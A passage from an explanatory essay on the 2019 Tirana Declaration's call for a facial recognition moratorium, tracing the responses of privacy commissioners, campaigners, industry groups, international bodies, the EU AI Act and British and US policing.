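Both groups wanted safeguards before deployment, but they disagreed about whether deployment had to wait for national rules. Under the Tirana request, a police force that wanted face-matching cameras in a railway station would have to wait until its country had adopted adequate rules. The 2020 resolution would let the force go ahead once it had a lawful basis and safeguards, and had shown that the cameras were proportionate and that no less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The commissioners also resolved to spend the next year identifying the most dangerous uses and drafting principles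 for them.

Rotenberg was disappointed with the resolution. In the *CAIDP Update*, published by his new research group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which he directed, he wrote that it "stopped short of endorsing a formal ban", which he said many human rights advocates had urged in Tirana. He was not a neutral judge, since he had made the request himself, and he had presented a moratorium, not a ban. He also noted that civil society had played little part in the 2020 meeting, where the European consumer group BEUC was the only organisation with observer status.

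The principles were due in 2021, but the commissioners adopted them a year late, in Istanbul in October 2022. More than 120 authorities took part, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Principles and Expectations for the Appropriate Use of Personal Information* (2022) contains six principles for organisations that use facial recognition:

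1. **Lawful basis:** they should have a clear legal ground for collecting and using biometrics.
2. **Reasonableness, necessity and proportionality:** they should be able to demonstrate all three.
3. **Human rights:** they should assess and protect against unlawful or arbitrary interference with privacy and other rights.
4. **Transparency:** they should be open with the people and groups affected.
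5. **Accountability:** they should have clear and effective ways of answering for their use.
6. **Data protection:** they should respect all data protection principles, including those above.

Under the guidance, an organisation should assess necessity and proportionality before it buys a system, so that money already spent does not sway the result. It should also decide in advance how little benefit would lead it to stop. Convenience is not enough to show necessity. The Swedish school's attendance camera would almost certainly have failed this test because teachers could call the register instead.

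The commissioners wrote these six principles for organisations that build, supply or use facial recognition. They accepted that governments have an important role in creating legal frameworks, but declared that subject "out-of-scope". The Tirana signers had appealed only to governments, so the principles do not address their main request.

Several authorities, including all those in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), went further than the Tirana signers and proposed bans on recognising people in publicly accessible spaces. The assembly's resolution warns organisations about these proposals but does not adopt them.

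The commissioners thanked civil society groups for helping to refine the principles. They listed earlier contributions to the debate, including guidance from regulators, the Council of Europe and UNESCO, but did not include the Tirana declaration. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions* shows that in 2023 they passed resolutions on subjects such as generative AI and employment, but no further resolution on facial recognition.

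### How supporters used the declaration

Some signers expected little from governments. "I don't think that countries will magically adopt this moratorium," Schneier wrote when he invited his readers to sign. Several of those readers doubted it would work even if countries adopted it. One asked how a ban on government use would stop private companies from matching faces and selling the results to governments. Another, posting as Rolf Weber, had no objection to cameras that check passers-by against a list of dangerous people and immediately delete the faces that do not match. A third replied that the deletion rule would be the first safeguard to be dropped, and that the list would grow.

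EPIC quoted the declaration's four demands in a February 2020 statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, which was about to hold a hearing on the Department of Homeland Security's use of biometrics. EPIC asked the committee to enter the statement in the hearing record. It also cited a call by Senators Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, for the border agency to suspend facial recognition until travellers could reliably opt out.

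The declaration served mainly as evidence of international support, because EPIC's request concerned only one department. The request also covered face checks on airline passengers. EPIC had already sued the border agency over its procedures for people who refused these checks. Congress did not impose a moratorium.

Journalists and academics tend to mention the declaration only in passing. The *Reason* article that EPIC quoted in 2023 called it the "Albania Declaration" and used it in an argument for regulating AI. Peter Dauvergne, a professor of international relations at the University of British Columbia, listed its endorsement page in the bibliography of a 2022 *Third World Quarterly* article.

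Dauvergne thinks regulation is unlikely to prevent the harm from facial recognition, because companies exploit loopholes and lobby legislators, and surveillance tools tend to spread from one state agency to another. He considers bans especially necessary in the Global South, where many of the countries installing facial recognition have weak privacy laws and authoritarian rulers. If he is right, the rules that the Tirana signers wanted would often fail there.

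### The case against a halt

The best-organised opposition came four weeks before the declaration, so it was not a response to it. On 26 September 2019, 25 organisations and 15 individuals wrote to the US Congress to oppose bans on police use of facial recognition. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, signed the letter and published it as *Coalition Letter to Congress* (2019). Other signers included the National Police Foundation, the National Troopers Coalition and companies that sell the technology, such as NEC and Cognitec.

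The signers argued that without facial recognition, police would still have to search through photographs and video, but more slowly and less accurately, because the best systems "perform significantly better than humans". Police were already using the software to identify suspects, find missing children and combat sex trafficking. A ban would end these uses along with the harmful ones. The signers wanted Congress to expand testing and performance standards, develop guidance for police and improve training, while police continued to use the technology.

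This is a serious objection to a complete ban on police use, but a weaker one to the Tirana request, which does not clearly cover a detective's search for one missing child in stored photographs. Both groups wanted standards and differed mainly over whether deployment should wait for them. The Tirana signers did not estimate the harm a delay would do, which could be real if a new camera network would have found people the police missed.

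The accuracy claim also needs care when applied to live cameras. If a network scans 100,000 passers-by, two of them on a watchlist, and wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000, it will flag about ten innocent people. Even if it also finds both wanted people, most of its alerts will be wrong. Officers can check each alert before acting, but without the software no human would have compared all those faces with the list.

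Axios' *Tech trade groups oppose facial recognition ban* (2019) reported that Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the trade groups' letter, had also encouraged Congress to regulate government use of the technology rather than ban it. The Hill's *Tech trade groups rally against congressional calls to ban facial recognition technology* quoted Jim Jordan, the senior Republican on the House Oversight Committee, saying "it's time for a time out". The committee's Democratic chairman, Elijah Cummings, hoped to produce a bill by the end of that September.

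Campaigners replied most fully to these arguments in a June 2021 open letter published by Amnesty International. They wrote that better accuracy would only perfect the systems "as instruments of surveillance", and that police and border agencies already had enough staff and technology to keep people safe. They also argued that police experiments with surveillance have often criminalised poor and marginalised communities.

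The campaigners answered the argument about safety less fully than the one about accuracy. They asserted that the violation of rights would "always" outweigh any benefit, but did not discuss the missing children or trafficking cases that their opponents relied on.

### The case for a permanent ban

The 2021 letter also gives campaigners' main objection to a moratorium. Its drafters, who included Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and the Tirana signer Access Now, accepted that a pause could allow time for evidence and democratic debate. They rejected a pause because they thought further investigation would "only further demonstrate" that using the technology in public spaces is incompatible with human rights. Amnesty said the letter was meant to help groups "move from a moratorium towards a ban".

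Less than two years after organising the Tirana declaration, EPIC announced that it had joined a call for a permanent ban (EPIC, 2021). The letter containing the call does not mention the declaration.

The argument is strongest for people who object to being identifiable whenever they go outside. No accuracy test or privacy law would remove that objection. But the Tirana Declaration also predicted the outcome of studies that nobody had done, and someone who thinks the benefits might justify some uses has no reason to accept the prediction. A moratorium has a political advantage because people who want strict rules and people who want a ban can both support it.

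The 2021 drafters also closed several gaps in the Tirana text. They covered recognition by gait and voice as well as by face, and asked companies to stop selling the systems and delete any models built on illegitimately acquired data. They specified the places they meant, including parks, schools, workplaces, stadiums and housing developments. Statewatch's *Global call to stop facial recognition surveillance* reported a shorter demand from 2023, in which more than 110 organisations and 60 individuals asked governments to stop using the technology to watch public spaces or people in migration and asylum settings.

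Some campaigners concentrated on regulating facial recognition rather than banning it. In 2025 the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO) presented principles for regulating police use at a session described in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #92 Eyes on the Watchers*. Speakers at the session used cases from Argentina and Hungary to show what happens without proper oversight.

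### The Council of Europe, the UN and UNESCO

Three international bodies addressed facial recognition in 2021, but none cited the Tirana declaration. A UN expert on freedom of expression had already called for a moratorium on export licences for surveillance technology in 2019, some months before the Tirana conference.

The committee that oversees Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, published *Guidelines on Facial Recognition* in 2021. It wrote that live facial recognition in "uncontrolled environments", meaning places people can freely enter, should be subject to democratic debate and "the possibility of a moratorium pending complete analysis". This raises a moratorium only as a possibility, and is closer to the 2009 Madrid request, which called for evaluation and debate, than to the Tirana demand for rules first.

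Most of the guidelines explain how to use the technology lawfully. Police may use live cameras where strictly necessary and proportionate, and must automatically delete the biometric templates of people who do not match. Private companies face stricter limits, and the committee wanted to bar them from using the technology in shopping malls and similar places.

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Michelle Bachelet, made a firmer request that September. In OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), she recommended that states impose a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, at least until the responsible authorities could demonstrate compliance with privacy and data protection standards, no significant accuracy problems, and no discriminatory impacts. States would also have to implement safeguards from one of her earlier reports.

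Her recommendation is clearer than the declaration on two points. It covers cameras already in use, and it puts the burden of proof on the authorities that want to use the technology. Her office repeated the call a year later, according to Biometric Update's *UN human rights office warns biometrics and digital ID among surveillance tools*, but neither report binds governments.

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It provides that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The provision goes further than a moratorium because it has no end date and does not depend on new rules. But it does not define mass surveillance, and the recommendation is not binding.

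In 2022, a Canadian parliamentary committee proposed a different way to end a moratorium. Police and companies would stop using facial recognition unless the privacy commissioner approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Global data privacy regulators set resolution on facial recognition at annual meeting*. An independent regulator, rather than the government, would then decide when the halt ended.

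### The EU's AI Act

The European Union came close to proposing a moratorium of its own. In January 2020 EPIC drew attention to a draft for the European Commission that suggested a ban of "up to five years" while safeguards were worked out. The Commission left the idea out of the white paper it published the following month.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, instead contains a ban with exceptions. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

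- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying suspects in certain serious crimes.

Police also need approval from a court or an independent authority, which they can seek afterwards in urgent cases. A country must first pass its own law allowing such use; otherwise, the ban applies there without exceptions.

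The Act does not cite the Tirana declaration and, unlike the declaration, allows some uses that opponents of bans defended in 2019, including searches for missing children. Its ban covers only live identification by police, who may still run face searches on recorded footage under separate rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, but it did not propose lifting the ban on live use.

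The Act also bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. This ban is relevant to the signers' demand to destroy unlawfully obtained data.

Much depends on national governments. In March 2025, for example, Hungary's parliament passed a law that banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants with facial recognition. Attending a march is not one of the serious crimes for which the AI Act permits live facial recognition, but the Act's ban on live use does not cover matching photographs after the event.

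### Police use in Britain and the United States

Britain has no equivalent of the EU ban. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The judges did not rule out the technology, and police continued to use it under revised policies. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework. In January 2026, without waiting for new legislation, it announced plans to increase the number of police vans with live facial recognition from 10 to 50.

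British shops also use facial recognition. Biometric Update, citing a company press release, reported that the London firm Facewatch recorded twice as many alerts in UK shops in 2025.

In the United States, Congress had not passed a general law on facial recognition by the end of 2025. Limits came instead from cities, states and lawsuits. A 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after a false match, bars the city's officers from arresting anyone based on a facial recognition result alone. They may still run searches. Meanwhile, federal use grew. In 2025 immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares the faces of people they stop with photographs in government databases.
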